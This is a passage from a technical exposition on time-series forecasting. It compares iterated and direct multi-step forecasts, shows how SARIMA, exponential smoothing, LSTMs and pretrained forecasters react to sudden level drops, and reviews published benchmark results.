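An ordinary difference on top of the seasonal one adds a trend. Suppose the load is 80% now and was 70% at the same time yesterday. A SARIMA$(0,1,0)(0,1,0)_{72}$ model adds 10 percentage points every day and forecasts a load of 110% in three days. Moving average terms can dampen the trend, but long forecasts from a model with both differences need checking against what is physically possible.

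The uncertainty grows in seasonal steps too. In the model behind the seasonal naive forecast, the error on the third day is the sum of three independent daily shocks. If the load were a random walk, in which every change is permanent, repeating the latest reading would give an error that is the sum of 216 20-minute shocks. A daily shock is usually larger than a 20-minute one, so the seasonal model has an advantage only if the days closely resemble each other.

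### Iterated and direct forecasts

SARIMA software normally produces iterated forecasts. It predicts one step ahead, treats that prediction as an observation, and then predicts the next step. A direct forecast uses a separate equation for each horizon, such as one that predicts the value two steps ahead from today's value.

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Let

$$y_t = 0.8\,y_{t-2} + w_t$$

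where the noise $w_t$ has a variance of 1. The even and odd time points form two unrelated series, so neighbouring values have no correlation. An analyst who fits a model with one lag therefore gets a coefficient of 0, apart from estimation error. The iterated two-step forecast is the mean, and its error variance is the variance of the whole series, $1/(1-0.8^2) = 2.78$. A direct forecast also uses only $y_t$ but relates it to $y_{t+2}$. It finds the coefficient 0.8 and has an error variance of 1.0, the lowest possible. An iterated model with two lags would do equally well, because the problem is the missing lag.

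The analyst could also keep the one-lag equation and choose its coefficient to minimise the two-step error. The best value is $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.894$, because applying it twice gives 0.8. This model matches the direct forecast two steps ahead, but its one-step error variance is 5.0, far worse than forecasting the mean. A misspecified equation can therefore need different coefficients at different horizons. Clements and Hendry (2008) give an analytical example of the same effect in *Multi-Step Estimation for Forecasting*. For correctly specified models, they find that smaller biases in short samples do not justify choosing coefficients to suit the horizon.

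If the model is correct, iterating makes better use of the data. For a series with one lag, a true coefficient of 0.5 and 100 observations, the correct coefficient 12 steps ahead is $0.5^{12}$, or 0.0002. Iterating even a poor one-step estimate of 0.6 gives a 12-step coefficient of only 0.002. The direct method estimates the 12-step coefficient from the data with a standard error of about 0.13, which adds noise to the forecast and raises the error variance by about 2%. More lags would raise it further.

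*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for linear systems with several variables. When the model observes everything that determines the system's future, iterating a one-step model gives the lowest error in large samples. When it observes only part of that information, a direct model can have much less bias than the iterated one. In the two-lag example, the unobserved part is the value one step earlier.

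According to *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025), measurement noise also favours direct forecasts, while noise that affects later values tends to favour iterated ones. For example, a cluster might have a fixed daily pattern with a variance of 9 and independent measurement noise with a variance of 1. Readings one, two or three days apart then all have a correlation of 0.9. A model with one seasonal term fits $\Phi = 0.9$, so its iterated three-day forecast keeps only 73% of the pattern, although the real pattern has not faded. The error variance of this forecast is 2.19, compared with 1.90 for a direct three-day forecast, which uses 0.9, and 2.00 for the seasonal naive forecast.

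### Results on 170 economic series

Theory alone cannot settle whether direct or iterated forecasts are better, because nobody knows how wrong a model is for a real series. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, therefore tested both on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They refitted autoregressive models every month, using only earlier data, and forecast 3 to 24 months ahead. The table shows the mean squared error of the direct forecasts divided by that of the iterated ones, averaged over the series. A value below 1 means the direct forecasts had lower error on average.

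| Series and number of lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All other series, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All other series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Direct forecasts clearly helped only for the 35 series on prices, wages and money, and only with four lags. These series seem to depend on values from more than four lags back, so a four-lag model leaves out useful information, as the one-lag model did in the two-step example. Adding lags helped more than switching to direct forecasts. At 12 months, switching reduced the four-lag model's error by 13%, while extending the iterated model to 12 lags reduced it by 20%. For the other 135 series, iterated forecasts were as good or better on average, and their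 advantage grew with the horizon.

Iterated forecasts are therefore a sensible default for a linear model with enough lags, particularly when the history is short or the horizon long. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reach much the same conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Direct forecasts become attractive when the model leaves out lags or other influences and there is enough data to fit a separate equation for each horizon. They can also help when the mean has shifted in the past, since Chevillon (2016), in *Multistep forecasting in the presence of location shifts*, finds that they are relatively robust to such shifts and that this benefit grows with the horizon.

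In an earlier paper, *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, Chevillon and Hendry (2004) go further and state that direct estimation improves accuracy in finite samples only if the model is misspecified and the process is non-stationary. This is too strict as a general rule, because the process in the two-step example is stationary. The iterated and direct approaches can also be combined. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, describes methods that correct iterated forecasts with a direct model of their errors.

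### How errors grow when a network is iterated

An iterated forecast applies the same coefficient error at every step. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) shows this for a model with one lag. If the true coefficient is $\phi$ and the estimate is $\phi + \delta$, the forecast $h$ steps ahead uses $(\phi+\delta)^h$ instead of $\phi^h$. Daily data provide more observations than monthly data, which makes $\delta$ smaller, but a one-year forecast then takes 365 steps instead of 12.

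The paper describes the growth of this error as exponential, which is true only if the estimated coefficient is above 1. A coefficient of 1.01 would make a deviation 8.6 times as large after 216 steps. With a true coefficient of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.95, the error rises from 5% of the initial deviation after one step to 26% after 13, then shrinks as the forecasts from both coefficients return to the mean. A stationary linear model therefore keeps this error bounded. An LSTM has no comparable guarantee, because training on one-step errors does not ensure that repeated forecasts return to a sensible level.

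Networks that output many values per run need fewer iterations. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting*, tested a network called TimeMixer on hourly electricity data. It read 96 values and predicted the next 96, so a 720-step forecast took eight runs. The network's error was up to 28.8% higher when it received its own predictions than when it received the true values. They attribute the gap to accumulated errors, but the true values also contain newer information, and even a perfect iterated model would do worse without it.

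The fairer comparison is with a network trained to output the whole horizon. The iterated forecasts were as good or better in seven of 12 cases, which covered two networks and three datasets. Iteration may do well because it can reduce bias, according to Green and colleagues, since applying a nonlinear function twice can produce relationships that one application cannot represent. In their test on 15-minute electricity data, a very small iterated network had a lower average error than a direct one, though its results varied more between training runs. But they forecast only two steps ahead, so the test is weak evidence about iterating 72 times.

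### Ten months of New York temperatures

The clearest case of an iterated LSTM going wrong comes from Rajeev, Mudenahalli Ashoka and Tiparaddi's *Hybrid SARIMA—LSTM Model for Local Weather Forecasting* (January 2026). They fitted their models to about 80% of a daily weather dataset for New York City from 2020 to 2023, then forecast the average temperature on each of the last 293 days without any new observations.

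| Model | MAE | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 2.65 °C | 3.34 °C |
| LSTM | 8.01 °C | 9.32 °C |
| Hybrid | 2.41 °C | 3.33 °C |

SARIMA followed the yearly cycle but missed most short warm and cold spells. The LSTM's forecasts stayed plausible for several weeks but drifted far from the actual temperatures after about 80 to 100 days. Unlike the cluster LSTM, it had information about the season, because its 14-day input window included the time of year, encoded as a sine and a cosine.

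The SARIMA model's seasonal terms do not explain its stability. They used a season of 12 steps, which suits monthly data, but the data here are daily, and a 12-day cycle has no obvious meaning for the weather. The yearly cycle came from the same sine and cosine terms. A simple average for each day of the year might have done as well as SARIMA, but the study does not include that baseline, or one that uses the temperature on the same date a year earlier.

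The cause of the LSTM's failure is also uncertain. Besides temperature and the time of year, its inputs included dew point, wind speed, visibility and air pressure. The network predicts only temperature, and the paper does not explain what values it received for the other variables during the forecast. Unrealistic values for those variables could have distorted the temperature forecasts. Testing a direct LSTM would have separated the effect of iteration from that of the network itself, but Rajeev and colleagues did not do this.

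The hybrid adds an LSTM's forecast of SARIMA's errors to the SARIMA forecast. From the sixth day on, a decay factor of 0.92 reduces this correction. If the factor compounds daily, as the description suggests, the 293 daily corrections together have the weight of only about 16.5 full ones. The hybrid's lower MAE amounts to about 70 °C less total error over the 293 days, so the corrections would have had to average at least 4.3 °C before decay. That is well above SARIMA's average error, which makes the result hard to reconcile with the method.

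The test covers one city and one forecast origin. Errors on neighbouring days are related, so the 293 days amount to far fewer than 293 independent trials. The study shows that an iterated LSTM can fail badly over ten months, but not how often it does. The gap between 8.01 and 2.65 is large enough to take seriously as a warning, but the one between 2.65 and 2.41 could easily change with another starting date.

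### Networks that output the whole horizon

A network can avoid iteration by producing all future values in one run. It turns the input window into a set of numbers, and a final layer calculates each future value as a different weighted sum of those numbers. This is a form of direct forecasting, but all horizons share the earlier layers, so the network does not have to learn everything separately for each step.

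The final layer still grows with the horizon. For an LSTM with 20 units, it has 63 weights for three outputs and 4,536 for 216. A longer horizon also leaves fewer training examples. Twelve days of cluster data with a six-reading window yield 643 examples of a three-day forecast, and these overlap so much that they contain only about four separate three-day periods.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SACQ* that another weakness is the final layer's fixed weights. The layer cannot ignore a corrupted part of the input, so one faulty stretch can affect the entire forecast. Their alternative makes a rough forecast with such a layer, then lets each section of the forecast draw on the most relevant parts of the history. They report that it handles corrupted inputs much better.

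Errors usually rise along the horizon whichever method a network uses. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* found a steady rise in most of the networks it tested on electricity data. It treats the rise as a sign that errors propagate, but a rise alone cannot establish this, because even the best possible forecast normally gets worse further ahead. The review also cites tests on tourism data in which neural networks did well at long horizons and traditional models did well at short ones, the opposite of the result on the clusters.

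### Four years ahead in the nine-process simulation

After seeing the main results, Ebrahim and colleagues extended their simulation from 12 to 48 steps, or four years of monthly data. The table shows each method's worst ratio to the best method in each part of the horizon, excluding the process with S-shaped growth. TimesFM-2.5 is an earlier version of Google's model, and Chronos-2 is a pretrained forecaster from Amazon.

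| Method | Steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 3.33 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| Automatic ETS | 3.49 | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.66 | 1.88 | 1.87 |

TimesFM-3 had the smallest worst-case ratio for the first two years, and automatic ARIMA had the smallest for the last two. In the median case, TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method at steps 25 to 48, with a ratio of 1.064 against ARIMA's 1.092. Someone who forecasts many different series might therefore still prefer TimesFM-3, but needing to avoid a large miss on any one of them is a reason to choose ARIMA. ARIMA's worst ratio fell from 2.11 to 1.41, but its forecasts may not have become more accurate, because the ratio also falls when the best method gets worse.

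The pretrained models look better if the S-shaped process is left out. With 200 values of history, the series had levelled off near 200 before the forecast began, and it stayed there. All three pretrained models forecast a decline, and their average forecasts at step 48 were 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2. TimesFM-3's MASE over the 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for a forecast that repeated the last value.

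Iteration cannot explain TimesFM-3's decline, because the model outputs the whole horizon in one run. Its training data include Wikipedia page views and Google search volumes, in which surges of interest often fade, so it may have learned to forecast a fall after a rise. Ebrahim and colleagues did not test any explanation. They advise users to compare long forecasts from such models with the recent level of the series, which would have exposed this error immediately.

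## What a sudden drop does to each forecast

Comparing a long-range forecast with the recent level only works if the recent level is a good guide to future values. After a sudden drop it may not be, and forecasting methods differ widely in how quickly they adjust to the new level.

Suppose a cluster's load has been at 60% for weeks, then falls to 20% between two readings and stays there. Readings arrive every 20 minutes, or 72 a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, the load has no noise and no daily pattern. Every method misses the first low reading by 40 points. The table shows what each one forecasts afterwards if it receives all new readings but keeps the coefficients it had before the drop:

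| Method | After 1 low reading: next step | After 1 low reading: 20 steps ahead | After 5 low readings: next step | After 72 low readings: next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, coefficient 0.8 | 28 | 59.5 | 28 | 28 |
| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.3 | 48 | 48 | 26.7 | 20 |
| Seasonal naive, daily season | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Ordinary and seasonal difference | 20 | 20 | 20 | −20 |
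| The same with a seasonal moving average term of −0.7 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 |

### Returning to the old mean

The autoregression in the first row is stationary, with one lag and a mean of 60. Right after the drop, its forecast $h$ steps ahead is

$$\hat{x}_{T+h} = 60 + 0.8^h\,(20 - 60)$$

This gives 28 for the next step, 46.9 for the fifth and 59.5 for the twentieth. More low readings do not improve these forecasts, because the constant of 12 in $12 + 0.8 \times 20 = 28$ preserves the old mean. A month after the drop, the model still overestimates the next reading by 8 points and still forecasts close to 60 for the following day. The SARIMA model for the cluster SD had no differencing either, so new readings alone would not have changed its mean.

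Refitting the model helps mostly at short horizons. Suppose the estimation window covers 12 days and the load was low only on the last day. Suppose also that the readings vary around each level with a standard deviation of 5 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8. The estimated mean is about 56.7, and the level shift raises the estimated coefficient to about 0.97. The refitted model forecasts 21.2 for the next step and 25.8 for the fifth, which is much better than before, but it forecasts 53.6 for a day ahead.

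### Gradual adjustment

Exponential smoothing has no fixed mean to return to. With a weight of 0.3 on the latest error, 70% of the remaining gap survives each new reading, so after $n$ low readings the forecast is

$$20 + 40 \times 0.7^n$$

The smoothing forecast is 48 after one low reading, 26.7 after five and 21.1 after ten, and it is the same for every horizon. At first the autoregression predicts the next step better, with an error of 8 points against 28 for smoothing. But its next-step error stays at 8 points, while that of smoothing shrinks, and from the twelfth forecast after the first low reading onward, the autoregression has the larger total error.

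Versions of exponential smoothing with a trend can overshoot because they project part of a single drop forward as a continuing decline. Suppose the method also changes its slope by 3% of each error. After five low readings, its next-step forecast is 19.7, which is almost exactly right. But by then the slope has reached −2.9 points per reading, so the forecast for 20 steps ahead is −35.

### Repeating the drop a day later

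The seasonal naive forecast replaces old values one at a time. In a three-day forecast made right after the drop, one of the 72 values is 20 and the rest are 60. If the forecaster updates it with every reading, it stays 40 points too high for the rest of the first day and is correct after that.

The model with both differences, SARIMA$(0,1,0)(0,1,0)_{72}$, adjusts at once but then makes a strange mistake. Its next-step forecast is the latest reading plus the change at the same time yesterday:

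$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = x_t + (x_{t-71} - x_{t-72})$$

For most of the first day after the drop, yesterday's change is zero and the forecast is 20, which is correct. At noon on Tuesday, 24 hours after the load fell, yesterday's change is $20 - 60 = -40$, so the forecast is $20 - 40 = -20$. Without updates, the forecast repeats Monday's fall at noon every day, so a three-day forecast made right after the drop is 20 on the first day, −20 on the second and −60 on the third. With regular updates, only the forecast for Tuesday noon is wrong, because the actual change at that time is zero and this becomes the new pattern.

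A seasonal moving average term uses the previous day's error to reduce the false drop. The real drop produced an error of −40. With a coefficient of −0.7, the term adds $-0.7 \times (-40) = 28$ to the forecast for the same time on the next day. The predicted change is $-40 + 28 = -12$, so the forecast is 8 instead of −20. Without updates, the forecast still falls another 12 points each day, reaching −4 on the third day.

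With updates, the false drops continue but become smaller. The first three are 12, 8.4 and 5.9 points, and the whole series adds up to 40. With a coefficient of −0.9, the first false drop is only 4 points, but the later ones fade more slowly and the total is again 40. The seasonal term therefore spreads the error over many days, which is usually better than a single large miss but can be hard to notice.

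An ordinary moving average term also has a drawback after the drop. With a coefficient of −0.7, it would raise the next-step forecast from 20 to 48, the same forecast that exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 would give.

### A network's window before, across and after the drop

A network's forecast depends on where its input window lies relative to the drop and how the software scales the inputs. For example, a network might have a window of six readings and have trained only on calm data with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. As long as the whole window lies before the drop, its inputs are normal and it forecasts about 60, whichever form of scaling the software uses.

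Once all six readings are at 20, scaling with the stored training statistics turns each into −8. If no training reading was below 45, for example, the lowest input during training was −3, so the new inputs are far outside the training range. An LSTM may then be unable to forecast 20. Its hidden values lie between −1 and 1, so the weights of the last layer limit the output. With 20 hidden units, final weights of magnitude 0.1 and no constant term, the scaled output cannot go below −2, which corresponds to a load of 50. A linear network does not have this limit, but on such data it may well learn to forecast a return to 60, as the autoregression does.

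Training on other clusters with loads near 20 would bring these inputs into range, but the training data could still lack examples of the drop itself. Comparing new inputs with the smallest and largest training inputs is an easy way to detect loads outside the training range, but it misses unfamiliar sequences of loads within that range.

Per-window scaling avoids the problem of unfamiliar levels. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, introduced the usual form in 2022. *NoRIN* (2026) describes it as nearly universal in modern forecasting networks. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the window's own mean and standard deviation and $f$ for the network, the two steps are

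$$\tilde{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat{x}_{T+h} = \mu + \sigma f_h(\tilde{x})$$

The original version also has a trainable multiplier and offset, but Berthelier and colleagues found no benefit from them. They suggest the offset could help if the level always changed by a similar amount between the window and the forecast, but they rarely saw this in real data.

This method works well once the window lies entirely after the drop. The network receives the same inputs for small variations around 20 as it did for small variations around 60, and the last step adds 20 back. It recovers after six readings, while a network with stored scaling might never recover without retraining.

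The difficult period is when the window lies across the drop. The table shows the scaled output that the network would have to produce for a correct forecast of 20:

| Low readings among the six | Window mean | Window standard deviation | Output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3 | 16.3 | −2.04 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 20.7 | −1.29 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 21.9 | −0.91 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 20.7 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 16.3 | −0.41 |
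| 6 | 20.0 | noise only | 0 |

An output of 0 is a forecast of the window's mean. If the training series usually returned to their recent mean, the network probably outputs a value close to 0, so its forecasts fall gradually from 53.3 to 20, like a moving average. If the training series behaved more like random walks, the network has probably learned to repeat the latest reading, so it forecasts 20 immediately. Per-window scaling does not determine which behavior the network learns.

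The scaling also hides the size of the drop. With six readings, no scaled value can be further from zero than $5/\sqrt{6} = 2.04$, and a single low reading reaches this limit whether the load fell by 40 points or by 4, provided the noise is negligible. The inputs therefore never become extreme, but two events that might call for different forecasts can give the network identical inputs.

*Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) points out a further assumption, that the forecast period has roughly the same level and scale as the input window. When the level switches, restoring the window's statistics can suppress a real change. The paper therefore removes only part of the mean and scale, so that the network still receives some information about the level. *FreqLite* (2026) instead adds a measure of how much the level changed within the window, which is the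 mean of the later half minus the mean of the earlier half, divided by the standard deviation. In the example, this is −0.8 with one low reading and −1.8 with three. Both methods can help only once low readings have entered the window.

Old data outside a network's input window can distort its forecast through scaling alone, as an experiment with real hourly series from the M4 competition shows. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, trained a network called NHITS on artificial series and applied it to the M4 series without further training. The network received only the last 48 observations, but the software scaled them by the mean and standard deviation of the whole history. As this history grew from 96 observations to the full series, the network's error rose from 2.4 to 5.4 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. When the software scaled each window separately,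 the ratio was 2.1 with the short history and 1.9 with the full series. These series did not have one known level shift, so the result is only indirect evidence about drops.

### The same series with and without a shift

In a second experiment, Sprangers and colleagues measured the effect of a level shift directly. They generated monthly series of 144 values from SARIMA processes, then made a copy of each that was identical up to a single level shift of three times the series' median standard deviation. They forecast the last 18 values of both versions using the seasonal naive method, automatic ETS, and NHITS with an input window of 18 observations. They repeated this with five sets of 300 series.

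The table shows how much the shift raised each method's MASE. The divisor in MASE comes from the series without a shift, so the shift did not inflate it.

| Position of the shift | Seasonal naive | Automatic ETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 observations before the forecast | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| 36 before | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| 18 before | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.334 |
| 6 before | 1.140 | 0.150 | 1.393 |
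| 1 before | 1.620 | 1.441 | 1.903 |
| 6 after the forecast begins | 1.140 | 1.280 | 1.333 |
| MASE without a shift | 1.012 | 0.807 | 0.716 |

Without a shift, NHITS was the most accurate method. When the shift came six observations before the forecast, NHITS's MASE rose to 2.11, while automatic ETS had a MASE of 0.96.

No method could have anticipated the shift during the forecast period, so the error it added is a useful yardstick. That shift affected 12 of the 18 values. Missing a shift on all 18 would have added about one and a half times as much error, or 1.71 for seasonal naive, 1.92 for ETS and 2.00 for NHITS. ETS still had about 75% of this full added error with one observation at the new level, but only 8% with six. These percentages are close to those in the 60-to-20 example, where a smoothing weight of 0.3 leaves 70% of the gap after one reading and 12% after six.

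NHITS made about 95% of the full error caused by the drop when its window held one observation from after the drop, and 70% when it held six. Observations from before the drop made up nearly the same shares of the window, 94% and 67%, so a forecast of the window's mean would produce almost the same pattern. The network may have calculated something more complicated, but it adapted no faster than a plain moving average.

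When the shift was 18 observations back, the whole window was at the new level, but the shift still added an average of 0.334 to the error of NHITS. This average is unreliable because its standard error is 0.229, and the added error must have varied greatly between the five sets. Older shifts hardly affected NHITS, which benefited from its short window. By contrast, even a shift six years back raised the error of automatic ETS about 9% above normal, possibly because the shift led the software to choose a higher smoothing weight than the rest of the series required.

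These results apply to one network with a very short window. A longer window would have kept the shift among the inputs for longer, but a network trained on many series with shifts might have learned to rely more on the latest values. The researchers work for Nixtla, which develops the software they used, though this gives them no obvious reason to favour ETS over NHITS. Since each pair of series differs only in the shift, the experiment is much better evidence about adaptation than the cluster SD, where only the LSTM received new readings.

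### The jump in the nine-process simulation

In the level-shift series of Ebrahim and colleagues, methods have more time to adjust. The jump of 20 units leaves about 7 observations at the new level in the shortest series and 60 in the longest, and the level also wanders slightly. These are the mean MASE values over the next 12 steps:

| Length of history | Latest value repeated | Theta | Automatic ARIMA | Automatic ETS | TimesFM-3 |
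|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.801 | 1.327 | 0.802 | 0.766 | 0.807 |
| 48 | 0.947 | 1.115 | 0.925 | 0.869 | 0.825 |
| 96 | 1.006 | 0.963 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.844 |

The pretrained network TimesFM-3 had the lowest error at the two middle lengths, 4% to 5% below automatic ETS. ETS was better by 5% at the shortest length and by 2% at the longest. The network's average advantage is slight and would not justify changing methods for a single series. The jump inflates the MASE divisor most when there are few other observations, so the low values at length 24 do not mean that short series were easier.

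All methods except Theta had largely adapted. Theta adds half the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole history, and a jump tilts that line even if the level is flat before and after the jump. For a jump of 20 units in 24 observations, half the slope is about 0.5 units per step, so the forecast is roughly 6 units too high by step 12. With 200 observations, the error is less than 1 unit. After a drop, the line would slope downwards and the forecasts would keep falling.

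The researchers also tested upward and downward jumps of 3 to 15 standard deviations of the noise, placed between 50% and 85% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3 did slightly better relative to automatic ARIMA when the jump came later. It also seemed to do better when the jump was larger, but this effect was small enough to be due to chance. *TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark that tests a wider range of structural faults, found pretrained networks the most fragile of 21 models, so the good result on one clean jump may not extend to messier changes.

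The methods differed more in their prediction intervals. An 80% interval should contain the actual value 80% of the time. The classical methods' intervals contained it 97% to almost 100% of the time because they were much too wide. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained it 83% to 89% of the time.

A single drop is enough to explain the wide intervals. Suppose a model has made 99 forecast errors with a standard deviation of 2 and one error of 40 at the drop. The standard deviation estimated from all 100 errors is about 4.5, which widens the 80% interval from roughly ±2.6 to ±5.7. The usual calculation treats the large error like any other, so the interval narrows only as more ordinary errors accumulate.

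But the simulation favoured narrow intervals because its test period contained no jumps. If a cluster's load drops once a month, an interval that covers only the calm days is too narrow for planning. Pesaran and Smith give an example from finance, where models used before the financial crisis understated uncertainty because their short estimation windows covered a stable period and left out earlier turbulence.

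TimesFM-3's forecasts also reflected the old level, or at least a risk that was larger on one side than the other. Using the average of its nine quantiles instead of the median raised its error on this process from 0.835 to 0.875, but hardly changed it on most other processes. One explanation is that the network assigned some probability to a return to the old level, which pulled the average toward that level but left the median in place.

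### Lasting drops and passing dips

In the 60-to-20 example, a forecast could reasonably give a small probability to a return to 60 after the first low reading. If a brief sensor fault caused that reading, the next one is 60 again, but each method has already made the same forecast it would make after a lasting drop.

A sudden drop changes which methods look good. The model with both differences forecasts 20 and misses by 40 points. A day later it predicts another dip, immediately followed by a reading of 100, because it repeats the recovery as well as the drop. The autoregression misses by 32 points once and then forecasts 60 again. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 misses by only 12 points, and its error then shrinks by 30% with each reading.

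For exponential smoothing, a simple calculation shows the conflict. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest error, the sum of squared errors after the first low reading is

$$1600\,\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha(2-\alpha)} \quad\text{for a lasting drop,}\qquad 1600\,\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\quad\text{for a one-reading dip.}$$

| Weight $\alpha$ | Lasting drop | One-reading dip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,821 | 84 |
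| 0.3 | 1,537 | 282 |
| 0.6 | 305 | 686 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1,309 |

Raising the smoothing weight from 0.1 to 0.9 almost eliminates the error after a lasting drop, but makes the error after a temporary dip more than 15 times as large. The right weight depends on how often drops last. If 30% of drops from 60 to 20 last, the next forecast that minimizes expected squared error is $0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 60 = 48$, which is what smoothing with a weight of 0.3 produces. The forecast that minimizes expected absolute error is 60, because the series will probably return to that level.

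If passing dips never last longer than one reading, a second low reading proves that the drop is real, and the forecast should go straight to 20. Smoothing with a fixed weight of 0.3 goes only to 39.6, since it treats the second low reading like any other error. Pesaran and Smith describe a similar distinction in earlier work on weighting old data. Weights that decline smoothly, as in exponential smoothing, suit frequent small changes. For rare large changes, the best weights are constant within each period between changes and differ from one period to the next. They add that the date of a recent break may be easy to identify while its size remains uncertain, because few observations have followed it.

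Networks face the same conflict, partly because of how their inputs are scaled. In a six-reading window, one faulty reading of 20 lowers the mean to 53.3 and raises the standard deviation to 16.3, and both remain distorted until the reading leaves the window. *NoRIN* cites an analysis in which replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and a similarly robust measure of spread prevented very large errors on data with extreme values. The median here stays at 60, which is right if the reading was a fault. If the drop is real, the median is still 60 after two low readings, falls to 40 after three, and reaches 20 only after four.

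A method that keeps forecasting 60 until three low readings confirm the drop misses by 40 points two more times after the initial miss, which means 40 minutes of paying for unused machines. A method that moves to 20 at once avoids that expense, but if the dip is brief, it may leave the cluster with a third of the capacity it needs.

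## Networks trained on many series

A cluster with two weeks of history may have had one sudden drop or none, so its own data can hardly show whether its drops tend to last. Fifty clusters together may have had dozens of drops. A model trained on all of them could estimate how often a first low reading leads to a lasting drop, and could make a rough estimate of a normal day for a cluster that started only yesterday.

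Forecasters call a network global if it uses one set of weights for every series. A local model such as SARIMA has separate coefficients for each series. Nashold and Krishnan's main LSTM was also local, since they trained it separately for each cluster. A global model usually reads one series at a time but draws its training examples from all of them. With a one-week input window and a three-step horizon, training on all fifty clusters would raise the number of examples from 358 to 17,900, though they would cover the same 12 days.

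### Learning from unlike series

A global recurrent network won the M4 competition of 2018 on a broad mix of series from unconnected fields. This cast doubt on many researchers' assumption that global models work only if the series are related. In the winning hybrid, by Slawek Smyl, exponential smoothing estimated each series' level and seasonal pattern with coefficients specific to that series. A recurrent network with shared weights then forecast what remained after these were removed, so it did not have to learn each series' seasonal pattern from examples.

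Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) then showed that for any set of series, however different, some global model can forecast at least as well as a collection of local ones. A simple case illustrates why. Suppose each series shrinks towards zero by its own constant factor, without noise. A local model needs one coefficient per series. But the formula

$$x_t = \frac{x_{t-1}^2}{x_{t-2}}$$

is correct for all of them. After 8 and 4 it gives 2, and after 10 and 9 it gives 8.1. The last two values reveal the factor, so the model does not need to store it. With noise, two values are not enough, and the model needs a longer input window to work out what kind of series it has received.

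The proof does not show how to find such a model. *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2020) summarises three ways to make a global model flexible enough: more lags, nonlinear functions, and splitting the series into groups. The formula above uses the first two.

They also tested global models on artificial series from five types of process, two linear and three nonlinear. In some tests they cut one long series into many short ones, keeping the total amount of data the same. A local model then learned from only one short series, and a global model from all of them. Recurrent networks and ensembles of decision trees were competitive when the series were short or mixed, or when little was known about their patterns in advance. Linear models, whether local or global, were less promising under such uncertainty. Sharing data across series therefore helps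 most if the model is flexible enough to treat different series differently.

### Pretrained forecasters

Pretrained forecasters extend this idea to series from many fields. Ebrahim and colleagues describe one, Google's TimesFM-3, which scales each series, cuts it into patches of 32 consecutive values, and compares the patches with one another to find relevant parts of the history. The 12 days of data used to fit each cluster model would make 27 patches. The network forecasts in blocks of 64 steps, so a three-day forecast of 216 steps takes four blocks. Its training data contain more than a trillion real and artificial values.

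Most pretrained forecasters are transformers, but Meyer and colleagues note that the TiRex family uses xLSTM blocks, a newer form of the LSTM. Patches should make long histories easier for a recurrent network because it updates its state once per patch instead of once per reading. With 32 readings per patch, a week of cluster data takes 16 updates instead of 504. With an ordinary forget gate at 0.99, 85% of the old state would remain after 16 updates, compared with 0.6% after 504. TiRex has only 35 million weights, about a tenth as many as TimesFM-3, but its results below are often as good.

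The leading models have changed quickly. In August 2026, Google reported that TimesFM-3 ranked first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. In September, Meyer and colleagues reported that their t0-beta ranked third on the GIFT-Eval and fev-bench benchmarks, and was within 4% of the best model on GIFT-Eval. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that the largest Timestral model, with 209 million weights, ranks first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and the TIME benchmark. A version with 123 million weights comes within 0.2% of its score, so small differences at the top matter little for most users.

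Some of these models also accept information about the future, such as a production schedule or a planned shutdown, so a forecast could include a drop before it happens. On 30 benchmark tasks with such information, using it raised the skill score of Meyer and colleagues' smaller model, t0-alpha, by 6.3 percentage points. On other tasks, adding series known only up to the forecast origin raised the score by 2.7 points.

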